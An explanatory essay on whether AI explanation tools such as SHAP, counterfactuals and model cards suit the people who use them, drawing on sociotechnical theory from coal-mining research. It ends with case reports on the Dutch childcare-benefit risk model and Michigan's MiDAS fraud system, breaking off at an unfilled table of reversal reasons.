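# How well AI explanation tools fit the people meant to use them

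## Explanation tools, the people who depend on them, and what fit means

Explanation tools are software and documents meant to show why an AI system gave a particular output, or how the system works in general. A bank's data scientist might use one to find out why a credit model rated an applicant as risky. A hospital might put one on a doctor's screen beside a predicted diagnosis, and a company that releases a chatbot might publish a long document about how the chatbot was tested and its known limits. Most of the software comes from a research field called explainable AI, or XAI.

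The problem predates the term "explainable AI". Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component. Programs of that generation worked from written rules, so a programmer could print a trace of the steps behind a conclusion. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) write in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that developers often found these traces hard to interpret. The intended users understood very little of them, because the steps did not resemble reasoning that a doctor or a geologist would recognise.

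Most current models learn from data, and a large neural network has no list of rules to print. A few kinds of model, such as shallow decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. For the others, developers use post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the fact, usually by running a second program that describes the model's behaviour.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as an applicant's score, while a global explanation concerns the model's overall behaviour, such as which inputs counted most across last year's applications. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) recommend global methods mainly for developers and auditors, and local ones for people dealing with a single case.

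### Feature attribution and a worked loan example

Feature attribution gives each input, or "feature", a number for its contribution to an output. It is the field's main method. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Of these, 70.6% reported using feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques for it.

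The best-known technique rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to AI models under the name SHAP, now also the name of the common software. The inputs take the place of the players, and the gain to divide is the gap between this prediction and the average one. What an input adds depends on which other inputs one already knows, so the Shapley value averages its addition over every order in which the inputs could be revealed:

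$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is any set of inputs that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when input $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

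Take an invented bank model that estimates the risk of default from two inputs, income and debt. The average predicted risk over all applicants is 0.30. For one applicant, knowing income alone gives 0.45, knowing debt alone gives 0.50, and knowing both gives 0.70. Two inputs allow only two orders:

| Order of revealing | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25 |
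| Debt, then income | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The contributions sum to 0.40, the difference between the average of 0.30 and this applicant's 0.70. Each input adds 0.05 more when it comes after the other, so in this model low income and high debt each increase the other's effect. The Shapley value splits that extra 0.05 evenly between them, and readers can't recover it from the two final numbers.

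Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one number per input, only SHAP meets three conditions. The numbers must sum to the prediction, a missing input must get zero, and if an input's effect is at least as large in a second model, its number must not be smaller there. The proof depends on first defining what it means for an input to be unknown, and there is more than one way to define it.

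The bank's model needs both inputs to run, so to calculate the figure for "knowing income alone", an analyst must fill in debt values. The analyst could keep the applicant's income, fill in the debts of all other applicants in turn, and average the scores, or do the same using only the debts of people with the same income. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two methods give the same result only when the inputs are independent of each other, which income and debt rarely are. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by averaging over people who share the known inputs, but several of their practical approximations assume independence. If the choice of method moved the income-only figure from 0.45 to 0.55 and changed nothing else, income would get 0.225 and debt 0.175, and the bank would give the applicant a different main reason for the refusal.

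There are also rival attribution methods to choose from. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would score 1). Exact calculation also takes a lot of computing, since twenty inputs already form more than a million sets. Software therefore usually estimates the values by sampling, and Martens and colleagues warn that two runs with different random seeds can produce different sets of "important" inputs.

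Now put the two contributions, 0.175 and 0.225, in front of different readers. A developer can do something with numbers like these. Suppose the model also took in postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity. Large contributions from postcode over thousands of applications would be a good reason to look further. (They would not settle the matter. If the software averages over people who share the known inputs, postcode can pick up a contribution merely because it goes along with income, even in a model that ignores it.)

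The numbers are close to useless to a loan officer deciding whether to overrule the score. They describe how the model arrived at 0.70, and they would look the same if 0.70 were badly wrong. The officer would benefit more from knowing how often the model errs on similar applicants, or whether the file contains a fact the model lacks, such as a better-paid job that starts next month.

The applicant wants to know what to change. The 0.225 for debt reflects a comparison with other people's debts and does not measure how much the risk would fall if the applicant paid off a particular sum. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attribution with the effect of changing an input is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

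### Counterfactuals, highlighted images and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who is refused a bank loan on an annual income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They wanted explanations that help a person act, with three aims: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change for a better result next time. None of these aims requires describing the model's internal workings. Software can search for a counterfactual by trying altered inputs and checking the output.

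The search normally looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, but Wachter and colleagues note that this may not be the most helpful change, because it may involve something the person cannot alter. They suggest giving several counterfactuals that take into account what the person can change. All of them hold only for the current model with the other inputs unchanged, so an applicant who spends two years raising their income may return to find that the bank has replaced the model.

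Martens and colleagues show that the choice of explanation can greatly affect what a refused credit applicant learns. In one of their examples, the applicant receives a SHAP list of the top 100 inputs, when a counterfactual would have shown that $200 more income was enough for approval. In another, the bank offers a counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan size but withholds the most important one, that the model would have approved the same applicant as a man, so even a true counterfactual can hide grounds for complaint.

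For images, the usual tool is a heat map laid over the picture. *Grad-CAM* (2016) takes the score for one label, say "dog", and uses its gradients at the network's final convolutional layer, which measure how sensitive the score is to activity there, to make a coarse map of the regions that mattered for the prediction. In tests with people, the maps helped untrained users pick out the stronger of two networks, though that is closer to a developer's task than to a radiologist's. Preece and colleagues, who show a heat map from a traffic-congestion monitor, warn that users may trust a system less if the bright patches correspond to nothing meaningful, because the system then looks alien. They add that users may take sensible-looking patches as confirmation of what they already believed.

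Preece and colleagues also show an explanation by similar examples for the same traffic monitor. The road image appears between two training images, one that the model rated slightly less likely to show congestion and one that it rated slightly more likely. Subject-matter experts have traditionally favoured this form, and readers don't need to know statistics to follow it, but they have to work out which of the many resemblances affected the model's rating.

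### Model cards and system cards

Documents are explanation tools too, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) classifies them that way. A model card or system card is a published document that describes a model or system, its tests and its limits. It is a global explanation, which means it describes the system in general but doesn't explain why the system gave a particular answer.

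*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record of a model's intended and out-of-scope uses, the data used to test it, and its performance by group, for instance by age and skin type together. The intended readers ranged from developers and policymakers to "impacted individuals", who might use the information in a card to pursue remedies. A later review, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model's outputs affect.

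The model cards developers publish give that worry some support. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a median card length of 451 words among the most downloaded models and 483 among the most liked. Of 18 popular cards examined more closely, 12 had explicit material on intended use, limits, risks or misuse. Those 18 were about twice as long as the typical popular card, so the share over all popular cards could well be lower. Among the 100 Hugging Face cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, roughly 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, and about 20% had anything on interpretability.

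The largest developers, by contrast, publish long documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems. The card it examined is 319 pages long, according to a LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*. A system card can cover more than the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, concerns a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, and a user of either product would need to know about the safeguards as well as the model. But *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most system cards concentrate on the model and omit other parts of the system, such as access controls, logging and data retention. End users are also less satisfied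 than builders with what developers disclose. Smith and colleagues asked both groups about several forms of disclosure, including public documentation, source citations and privacy policies. They found that 28% of end users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the people who build AI products.

### Who wants an explanation, and what for

Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, asked "explainable to whom?" and observed that the engineer of a self-driving car may need a different explanation than its passenger does. The term "stakeholder" usually means anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by an AI system. Preece and colleagues drew up an early list of four stakeholder communities in 2018: developers, who want their software to work; theorists, who want to understand neural networks; ethicists, a broad group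 of lawyers, journalists, social scientists and others concerned with fairness and accountability; and users. They noted that users hardly appeared in the research literature, although they thought dissatisfied users were the most likely cause of another collapse in AI investment.

Their category of users is very wide. In their example of an insurance company, it includes the employee who works with the tool, the director of the firm and the client who applies for a policy. These people want different things and have very different amounts of power. An earlier, more detailed scheme by the same group had six roles, including separate ones for people who operate a system, people who make decisions based on its output, people those decisions concern, auditors, and people whose data trained the model.

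The distinction between end users and affected people matters most for judging fit. An end user, such as a nurse or an analyst, works with or consults the system but didn't build it. An affected person is someone the system helps make decisions about, and may never see the system. Dhar and colleagues separate the two and roughly estimate what each group knows. The table applies their grouping to the loan.

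| Group | In the loan case | Knowledge of lending | Technical knowledge | Main goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Data scientist | Low | High | Debug and improve the model |
| End users | Loan officer | High | Low | Decide a case |
| Auditors and regulators | Compliance officer | Medium | Medium | Check fairness and legality |
| Affected people | Applicant | Low | Low | Understand or contest the decision |

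Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that one person can hold several of these roles. People within a group also differ. For example, a senior cardiologist and an exhausted junior doctor are both end users.

The goals in the table correspond to four purposes of explanation: debugging, deciding, auditing and contesting. The law also requires some explanations beyond those people want. Martens and colleagues include another purpose, winning acceptance for the system, which can undermine good decisions. For example, a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis encourages the doctor to accept it, an error called overreliance.

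Respect for people's dignity differs from the other purposes because it does not depend on what the explanation achieves. A bank may still owe a loan applicant an explanation even if that person has no grounds for appeal and no prospect of a loan. Dhar and colleagues approach this idea through what they call epistemic inequality. They argue that developers get detailed access to a model's workings, while patients, applicants and defendants, who have the most at stake, often get vague rationales.

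### Four questions that define fit

Researchers call the combination of people, technology, tasks and organisational structure a sociotechnical system. Sociotechnical fit is the degree to which a tool suits its user's knowledge, task and organisation, including the user's power to act on what it shows. We can assess fit by asking whether the user can understand the explanation, whether it answers the question the task poses, whether it arrives in time and in a usable form, and whether the user can act on it.

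Understanding is the requirement designers most often have in mind, and it is hard to meet. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents had difficulty explaining results to end users. Yet a loan officer could take a course on Shapley values, understand 0.175 and 0.225 perfectly, and still not know whether to overrule the score. More training in the method would not help, because the explanation does not fit the officer's task.

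How quickly an explanation must arrive and what form it should take depend on the setting. Dhar and colleagues note that some common attribution methods query the model hundreds of times for one explanation, which causes noticeable delays. These delays are acceptable for a developer but not for a nurse responding to an alarm. Form includes where the explanation appears, and 38.2% of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents named integration into workflows as a difficulty.

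The power to act is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it lies mostly outside the tool. An officer who understands why a score is wrong gains little if the bank forbids overrides, or allows them only with paperwork that nobody has time for. Telling an applicant to earn £15,000 more is clear, relevant and prompt, but most applicants can't do it.

A hospital example from Dhar and colleagues shows how the answers can differ within one design. They imagine a model that predicts whether a patient with chronic heart failure will be back in hospital within 30 days, and a clinician who must decide quickly whether to intervene. Given the clinician's needs and the hospital's small budget, they choose a ranked bar chart of SHAP values. The chart is quick to read and the clinician has the authority to act, but it may not answer the clinician's question. If previous admissions top the chart,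 the clinician learns why the score is high, but nobody can undo an admission, and the chart doesn't show which treatment would lower the risk. Dhar and colleagues also point out that the patient gets no explanation.

An explanation can also fit its users without being true. Ehsan and Riedl trained a network on remarks by people playing the video game *Frogger*, then used it to produce plain-language reasons for an AI player's moves. People who watched videos of the AI playing found the reasons satisfying. The method is fast because it does not accurately show how the AI player decides. The reasons were ones a human player might plausibly have given, and viewers could not tell whether they matched the actual cause of a move.

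## How sociotechnical theory explains unintended outcomes

The idea of sociotechnical fit comes from research in British coal mines. In 1949 the mines were newly nationalised and the country depended on coal to rebuild its industry, but output was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there, published a paper on how mechanisation had affected working groups underground. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) describes how the research came about.

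Before mechanisation, small groups of miners took responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal and supervised themselves. The new machinery came with "longwall" working, in which many men work one long coal face. Managers split the job into single tasks and gave each man one. Supervisors took over coordination and, in Trist's account, became coercive.

Bamforth had come across an exception in the Haighmoor seam at his old colliery, where miners were using newer methods but had gone back to self-managing groups that swapped tasks and shifts. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high. The regional coal board refused to let the research continue and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in the 1951 paper, which is about conventional longwall working. Trist says the board feared losing control if groups elsewhere asked for the same freedom.

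### The same machinery under two ways of organising work

In a later study, Trist, Higgin and colleagues (*Alternative Work Organizations*) compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other face, which they called "composite", 41 men rotated among tasks and shifts and shared one pay packet equally.

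| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face time spent on work outside the main cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts missed | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The 78% includes an allowance for poorer haulage at the conventional pit. Without it the figure is 67%.

Most of the wasted time on the conventional face came from the way the groups affected one another. Managers paid the coal cutters by the yard, so the cutters lost nothing by leaving some coal for the next group to dig out. The men who shovelled the coal concentrated on tonnage and gave little thought to whether their roof supports would get in the way of the group that moved the conveyor. Each group accepted the extra work because it was paid for it. Such work took up 32% of the time, and jobs that one group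 had made for another accounted for 25 of those 32 percentage points. Nobody had planned this, and the managers could not see it. They described the seam as "very normal and well established", and when the researchers first showed them the results, they did not believe that the team's organisation might be the cause.

Trist and colleagues admit that one pair of faces can show the direction of the effect but not its size. The comparison also can't separate the effect of pay from that of the division of labour, because the composite face differed in both. A second comparison helps a little, because it involved two composite faces in one pit with the same pay agreement and equipment, where one team rotated more freely. The freer team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the work became heavier, single-day absences doubled in the more rigid team and hardly changed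 in the freer one. These differences are in the same direction as the original gap but much smaller, so shared pay may account for a good part of that gap.

### Joint optimisation

Trist first described the aim as a good fit between the social and technical sides of work. In the 1960s his colleague Fred Emery restated it as joint optimisation, the principle that an organisation should choose its technology and working practices jointly because the best version of each depends on the other. Emery held that if an organisation perfects only one, the whole will perform worse than it could.

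An invented example shows why. A bank is considering two explanation screens for its loan officers and two time limits for reviewing a case. The table gives the number of sound decisions per 100 reviews.

| | 3 minutes per case | 15 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Short screen | 80 | 82 |
| Detailed screen | 74 | 90 |

The bank starts with the short screen and three-minute reviews, which produce 80 good decisions. Its software team tries the detailed screen, sees good decisions fall to 74 and abandons it. Its managers try longer reviews with the short screen, gain two good decisions and conclude that the extra time is too expensive. Both tests are sensible, but the bank stays at 80 when it could have reached 90 by changing the screen and the time limit together. The detailed screen leads to six fewer good decisions when officers are rushed and eight more when they are not, which statisticians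 call an interaction.

Sarker, Chatterjee and Xiao (2013) explain in *How “Sociotechnical” Is Our IS Research?* that the sociotechnical approach has always had a second aim besides good decisions, which is a better working life for the people involved. A screen that produced 90 good decisions but exhausted the loan officers would fail by this standard.

### From coal to computers

Bostrom and Heinen (1977), in *MIS Problems and Failures*, brought the sociotechnical approach to management information systems, the business software of the time. Organisations were spending millions of dollars on systems that kept failing. Bostrom and Heinen argued that inadequate designs caused most of the staff behaviour that many people blamed for these failures, and that the designs were inadequate because of how designers thought about organisations and the people in them.

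The model has a social system, made up of people (their knowledge and attitudes) and structure (authority, roles and rewards), and a technical system, made up of technology and tasks. A change to any of these four components disturbs the others. When a bank installs an explanation screen, it changes the technology, but it also adds checking the explanation to the loan officer's tasks. The officer has to learn what the numbers mean, and someone has to decide who is accountable when the officer overrides the score. If the bank plans only the software, these other changes still happen, but nobody has planned for them.

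Bostrom and Heinen also listed seven conditions that lead designers to fail. *Why AI Deployment Fails in Organisations* (Rieskamp, Budnik and Mirbabaie, 2025) summarises the list and applies it to AI. The examples below come from that review.

One condition for unintended outcomes is designers' implicit theories about people, such as a belief that users are inefficient or resist change. Designers seldom state these beliefs, so nobody checks them. In AI, a common belief is that a model can't discriminate based on information it never receives. A team may remove information about disability from its data and still disadvantage disabled people, because the model detects speech patterns associated with a disability.

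Designers can also misunderstand their own responsibility. In 1977, the concern was that designers took full control of a change and left users no ownership of it. Rieskamp and colleagues apply this condition to AI systems that make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. They cite research in which managers followed unjust algorithmic recommendations without feeling guilty and in effect blamed the system.

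A non-systemic view means improving the software while ignoring its effects on everything around it. The standard example is predictive policing, where the model's output influences the data later used to train it.

Unintended outcomes also arise when an organisation sets limited goals, measuring efficiency and cost while treating the quality of people's work as secondary. If a firm judges a hiring model only by how well it matches candidates to past successes, the model will tend to exclude people with unusual careers, and the workforce will become more uniform.

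"Limited design referent group" refers to designing for only some of the people a system depends on or affects. In the 1970s, designers typically had managers in mind and ignored the clerks who entered the data. Designers of hiring software often overlook the applicants. Some minority applicants respond by changing how they speak or hiding parts of their identity.

Designers with a static view of development treat their work as a fixed sequence of steps, but people keep adapting to a system after its launch. For example, users become less vigilant after a long run of correct outputs. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and a test in the first week would miss it.

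The last condition is called "limited change technologies", where "change technologies" means methods for changing an organisation, such as redesigning jobs or resolving conflicts between departments. Many organisations rely on the software and a short training course. Rieskamp and colleagues report that simply reminding people of their accountability did not significantly reduce their inclination to follow flawed AI recommendations.

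### One chain from assumption to effect

In predictive policing, we can trace an unintended outcome from start to finish. Rieskamp and colleagues describe the general feedback loop, but the numbers here are invented. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have patrolled the north more heavily for years. Their records show 60 arrests in the north and 40 in the south.

1. A designer assumes that arrest records measure crime.
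2. The model learns from the records and ranks the north as the riskier district.
3. A police commander sends 80 of the next 100 patrols north.
4. Officers make one arrest per patrol wherever they go, which adds 80 arrests in the north and 20 in the south.
5. The designer retrains the model on all the records. These now show 140 arrests against 60, so the north's share has risen from 60% to 70%.
6. The new model rates the north as riskier still, and its predictions look accurate, because most of the arrests did take place there.

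Everyone in the chain has acted reasonably, yet the result is heavier policing of people who commit no more crime than their neighbours. If the commander had divided the patrols 60 to 40, in line with the records, the new arrests would also have split 60 to 40, and the original bias would have persisted without growing. In this example, the bias grows because of a staffing rule, which is part of the organisation's structure rather than the software.

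An explanation tool might not help. If the commander asked for a feature attribution, past arrests would probably get the largest number, which would correctly describe the model. The commander could easily take this as confirmation. They could not tell from the number that the patrols helped to produce the arrests.

### Ninety-one studies and seven conditions

Rieskamp and colleagues asked whether a framework from 1977 could account for the problems researchers now report with AI. They searched 51 journals in information systems and related fields and coded the problems in 91 studies. The broad themes were inequality, loss of trust, less meaningful work and the concentration of power. They assigned 13 specific problems, including bias, overreliance and job displacement, to the framework's seven conditions.

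Every condition matched at least two problems. Bias had the most causes, appearing under five of the seven conditions. Limited change technologies matched the most problems, nine of the 13, while designers' implicit theories matched only bias and dehumanisation. Yet Rieskamp and colleagues also describe implicit theories as the source of many of the other failures. If they are right, the mapping understates the influence of implicit theories.

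Some studies in the review concern explanations directly. In one, people who were less sensitive to fairness judged an AI system fairer because it was transparent, even though the system openly disclosed a gender bias. Another found that too much transparency in a complex setting can overwhelm people and reduce their trust. A designer who treats explanation as a technical feature, and adds as much of it as is available, would not expect either result.

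Benbya, Strich and Trieu (2025), in *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research*, argue that researchers usually examine unintended consequences only after the harm has appeared, and treat each one as an isolated event. They searched leading information systems journals up to November 2024 and found 72 papers, of which only 15 had unintended consequences as their main subject. Four of the 15 dealt with algorithmic systems. Many of the papers never defined the term.

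In one of their examples, healthcare organisations introduced safeguards to protect confidential information. The safeguards were badly designed and disrupted work, so staff found ways around them, which weakened the protection. A researcher who saw only the last stage would find staff disobeying the rules and might recommend stricter ones. A researcher who had followed the whole sequence would be more likely to recommend changing the safeguards.

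Benbya and colleagues also distinguish unintended consequences from unanticipated ones. A hospital may foresee that new software will make nurses type more and decide to accept that. The extra typing is unintended but anticipated, so better forecasting would not have prevented it. Benbya and colleagues therefore want researchers to state who did not intend a consequence, which action led to it, and who bears it. Unintended consequences can also be good. When prescriptions went digital, some pharmacists gained responsibility and professional influence that nobody had planned to give them.

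### Explanations designed for their designers

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg applied a similar criticism to explanation tools in 2017. They began with the software designer Alan Cooper's complaint that programmers who control design decisions make products for themselves. They argued that explainable AI risked the same problem because most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. They urged researchers to draw on what philosophy, psychology and cognitive science already know about explanation, and to focus their evaluations more on people than on technology.

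In Bostrom and Heinen's terms, this is mainly a case of a limited design referent group, because the researcher stands in for every reader. It also involves an implicit theory that an accurate description of a model is a good explanation of its output. Rieskamp and colleagues distinguish the first condition, in which perspectives are missing from the design process, from the second, in which mistaken perspectives are present. The two reinforce each other, since the people who could correct the mistake are not involved in the design.

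In the refused loan example, a data scientist might approve the Shapley values simply because they add up correctly. If no loan officer takes part in the test, nobody asks the officer's question of whether the score is wrong.

Miller and colleagues based their description of their own field on a light scan of its literature. The scan is evidence of what researchers were doing, but not of whether users would have made better decisions with other tools. The researchers' motive is also uncertain. They may understand that nurses differ from programmers but find experiments with nurses slow and expensive. In that case the relevant condition is limited goals, and teaching them about the psychology of explanation would change little.

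### Predictions that evidence could refute

The theory is more useful if it yields predictions that could turn out to be false. It yields at least four about explanation tools.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Developers who write explanations for other people will include what developers want to know and leave out much of what users need. | Users find that developers' explanations answer their questions as well as explanations by fellow users do. |
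| A tool made by developers for developers will help them more than it helps people with different knowledge and tasks. | Nurses or caseworkers gain as much from it in their work as developers do in theirs. |
| A better tool will do more good where staff also have the time and authority to act on it. | The tool improves decisions equally in offices where staff can't act on what they learn. |
| The effects of a tool will change as people get used to it. | Results from the first week still hold a year later. |

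The third prediction is the most distinctive, because it follows from joint optimisation. It is also the hardest to test, because a researcher has to vary both the tool and the organisation of work in the same study. An experiment that varies only the tool, like the software team's trial at the bank, could lead researchers to reject a good design because of how the work around it is organised.

Rival accounts of why explanation tools fail make different predictions. If they fail because they describe models inaccurately, a more faithful method should help developers, nurses and loan applicants alike, with no change to anyone's job. If people instead tend to accept any confident output that comes with a plausible reason, they would rely too much on the AI even if they had helped design its explanations. Cognitive fit theory, which concerns how well the presentation of information matches the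 mental work of a task, predicts that a better display would help but does not account for the organisation.

### Does the framework explain too much?

The mapping by Rieskamp and colleagues is weaker evidence for the theory than a review of 91 studies might seem. They fitted the conditions to the problems afterwards, using a literature made up largely of reported problems. Their search terms included "algorithmic bias", "digital divide" and variants of "inequality", so it is unsurprising that bias features so heavily. The review also has no comparison group of successful systems, and plenty of successful software probably had narrow goals and designers who consulted hardly anyone. To show that these conditions cause failure, a study would at least have to find them less often in successful systems than in failed ones.

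The categories overlap a great deal too. Thirteen problems and seven conditions allow 91 pairings, and Rieskamp and colleagues fill in 41 of them. No problem falls under just one condition. Overreliance, for example, appears under four: unclear responsibility, limited goals, a static view and limited change technologies. An analyst who finds overreliance in a hospital has therefore excluded only three possible causes, and could make a fair case for one of those. (The designers might have held an implicit theory that doctors always check what a computer tells them.)

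The conditions can also be stretched to fit different problems. In Rieskamp and colleagues' summary of the 1977 list, the problem with responsibility is that designers assume full control of the change. In their mapping, the problem is unclear accountability and the delegation of moral decisions to algorithms. The first problem is designers taking too much responsibility, and the second is nobody taking enough. If one condition covers both, it is hard to imagine a failure it would not fit. If every failure is certain to fit something on the list, finding a match provides no evidence for the theory.

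Rieskamp and colleagues offer the framework as a diagnostic tool and a starting point for empirical tests. Bostrom and Heinen had complained that practitioners moved straight from telling stories about a failure to proposing an instant solution. A list of possible causes can slow them down. Asking before a launch whether anyone has spoken to the caseworkers or decided who may override the system takes little effort, and the answers may be useful even if the list predicts nothing.

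This is a reasonable defence of a checklist, but calling it a diagnosis sets a higher standard. Two analysts who examine the same failure separately should identify the same conditions, and a remedy based on those conditions should work better than the one the organisation would have tried anyway. A literature review can't establish either. The coal researchers came closer to a proper test. They started with a hypothesis, specified which comparisons would support it, and then measured output and absence. Researchers could do the same with explanation tools.

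Another objection, reported by Sarker and colleagues, is that the sociotechnical approach is idealistic and neglects power relations. Two cases from Trist's own history lend this some support. The National Coal Board did not dispute his team's results from the Durham coalfield, but it had other priorities and did little with them. At a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, self-managing groups of weavers did better than anyone had expected, yet other mills did not copy them. When Trist asked why, the leader of the textile union said the other owners did not want to share power.

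These people knew about an arrangement that worked better but preferred to keep control, so their choice did not come from a mistaken view of organisations. A poor fit between an explanation tool and its users could sometimes be deliberate too. Suppose a lender gives refused applicants vague explanations because detailed ones would bring more appeals. The explanations serve the applicants badly but do what the lender intends. Involving applicants in the design would produce a better explanation, but the lender would still have no reason to use it.

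## Case reports of automated systems that went wrong in use

Researchers can use sociotechnical theory to label almost any failure after it happens, so they need cases detailed enough to show which part of a system caused the harm. Three well-known cases involve a Dutch benefits office, a Michigan unemployment agency and the sales staff of a Chinese firm. The Dutch office used a model that learned from data and gave officials no reasons. The Michigan agency used fixed rules that it had chosen itself. At the Chinese firm, the tool helped its intended users until their managers started using it for another purpose.

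### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

In the Netherlands, the state can cover much of working parents' childcare costs. The benefits office, then part of the tax administration, paid the money in advance and checked it against the real costs later. In 2013 it began using a risk model to choose which applications its staff should examine by hand. According to *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), the model learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but got no information about why the scores were high.

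One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

A high score led only to a check. Parents owed ruinous sums because officials read the benefit law as all-or-nothing. A parent who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the bill lost the whole year's benefit. For example, a parent who received €12,000 and had to contribute €1,500, but had receipts for only €1,200, could lose the entire €12,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019.

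Parents could object and appeal, but often did not know what they had to prove. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the office had told parents in one group of cases that their evidence was inadequate without saying what was missing. That same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the office, wrote that it had acted wrongly in those cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. A parliamentary inquiry, in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the office, and the government resigned in January 2021.

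Early official estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and more than 40,000 have since qualified for redress. These totals are weak evidence of how much harm the model did, because they include families who came under suspicion for any reason. Investigators singled out many parents because they distrusted the parents' childcare agency. The redress scheme also covers cases dating back to 2005, eight years before the model existed.

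### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened its new computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to claimants in October 2013. It was meant to process as much of each claim as possible without staff. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 federal appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, describes the system's fixed "logic trees", or chains of if-then rules. MiDAS had no learned model for detecting fraud.

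The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out the automated process stage by stage:

1. MiDAS flags a mismatch between records.
2. It sends the claimant a questionnaire.
3. It applies the logic trees and makes a finding.
4. It issues a notice of fraud.
5. It starts collecting the money, if necessary by intercepting tax refunds or garnishing wages.

According to the same opinion, on Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* page, a person could carry out some of these stages, but never the writing of the questionnaire.

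Many mismatches were produced by MiDAS's own calculations. Claimants reported their income weekly, but MiDAS used their total income for the quarter. The district court explained that the system divided this total evenly over the weeks, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. A hypothetical worker who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost the job and reported no income for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter, would have a total of $6,500, or an average of $500 a week. MiDAS would have compared $500 with each of the eight reports of zero and flagged the worker for possible misrepresentation.

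Under Michigan law, fraud also requires intent, which an average cannot show. The automated process assessed intent with multiple-choice questions, which claimants had ten days to answer. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to reply.

The Michigan Supreme Court's ruling in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes what happened to two men. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It did not declare its findings "null and void" and return the money until September. Teddy Broe did not protest at first because the agency had sent its messages to an online benefits account that he no longer opened. He appealed in April 2015, once he learned of them. The agency took his tax refunds in May, and he got a decision in his favour in November.

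#### How many findings were wrong

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used MiDAS to make roughly 50,000 fraud findings against about 40,000 people. MiDAS made more than 20,000 of these findings without human involvement. A review of the fully automated findings, made public in December 2016, found an error rate of 93%, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called the long use of a fully automated system "completely reckless" and demanded a review of every case, according to Michigan Public (2016).

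Staff had played some part in the other 28,000 or so cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them, upholding 7,582 and reversing 6,872 (47.5%). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave its reasons in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The case counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Reason for reversal | Share | Cases |
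|---|---|---|
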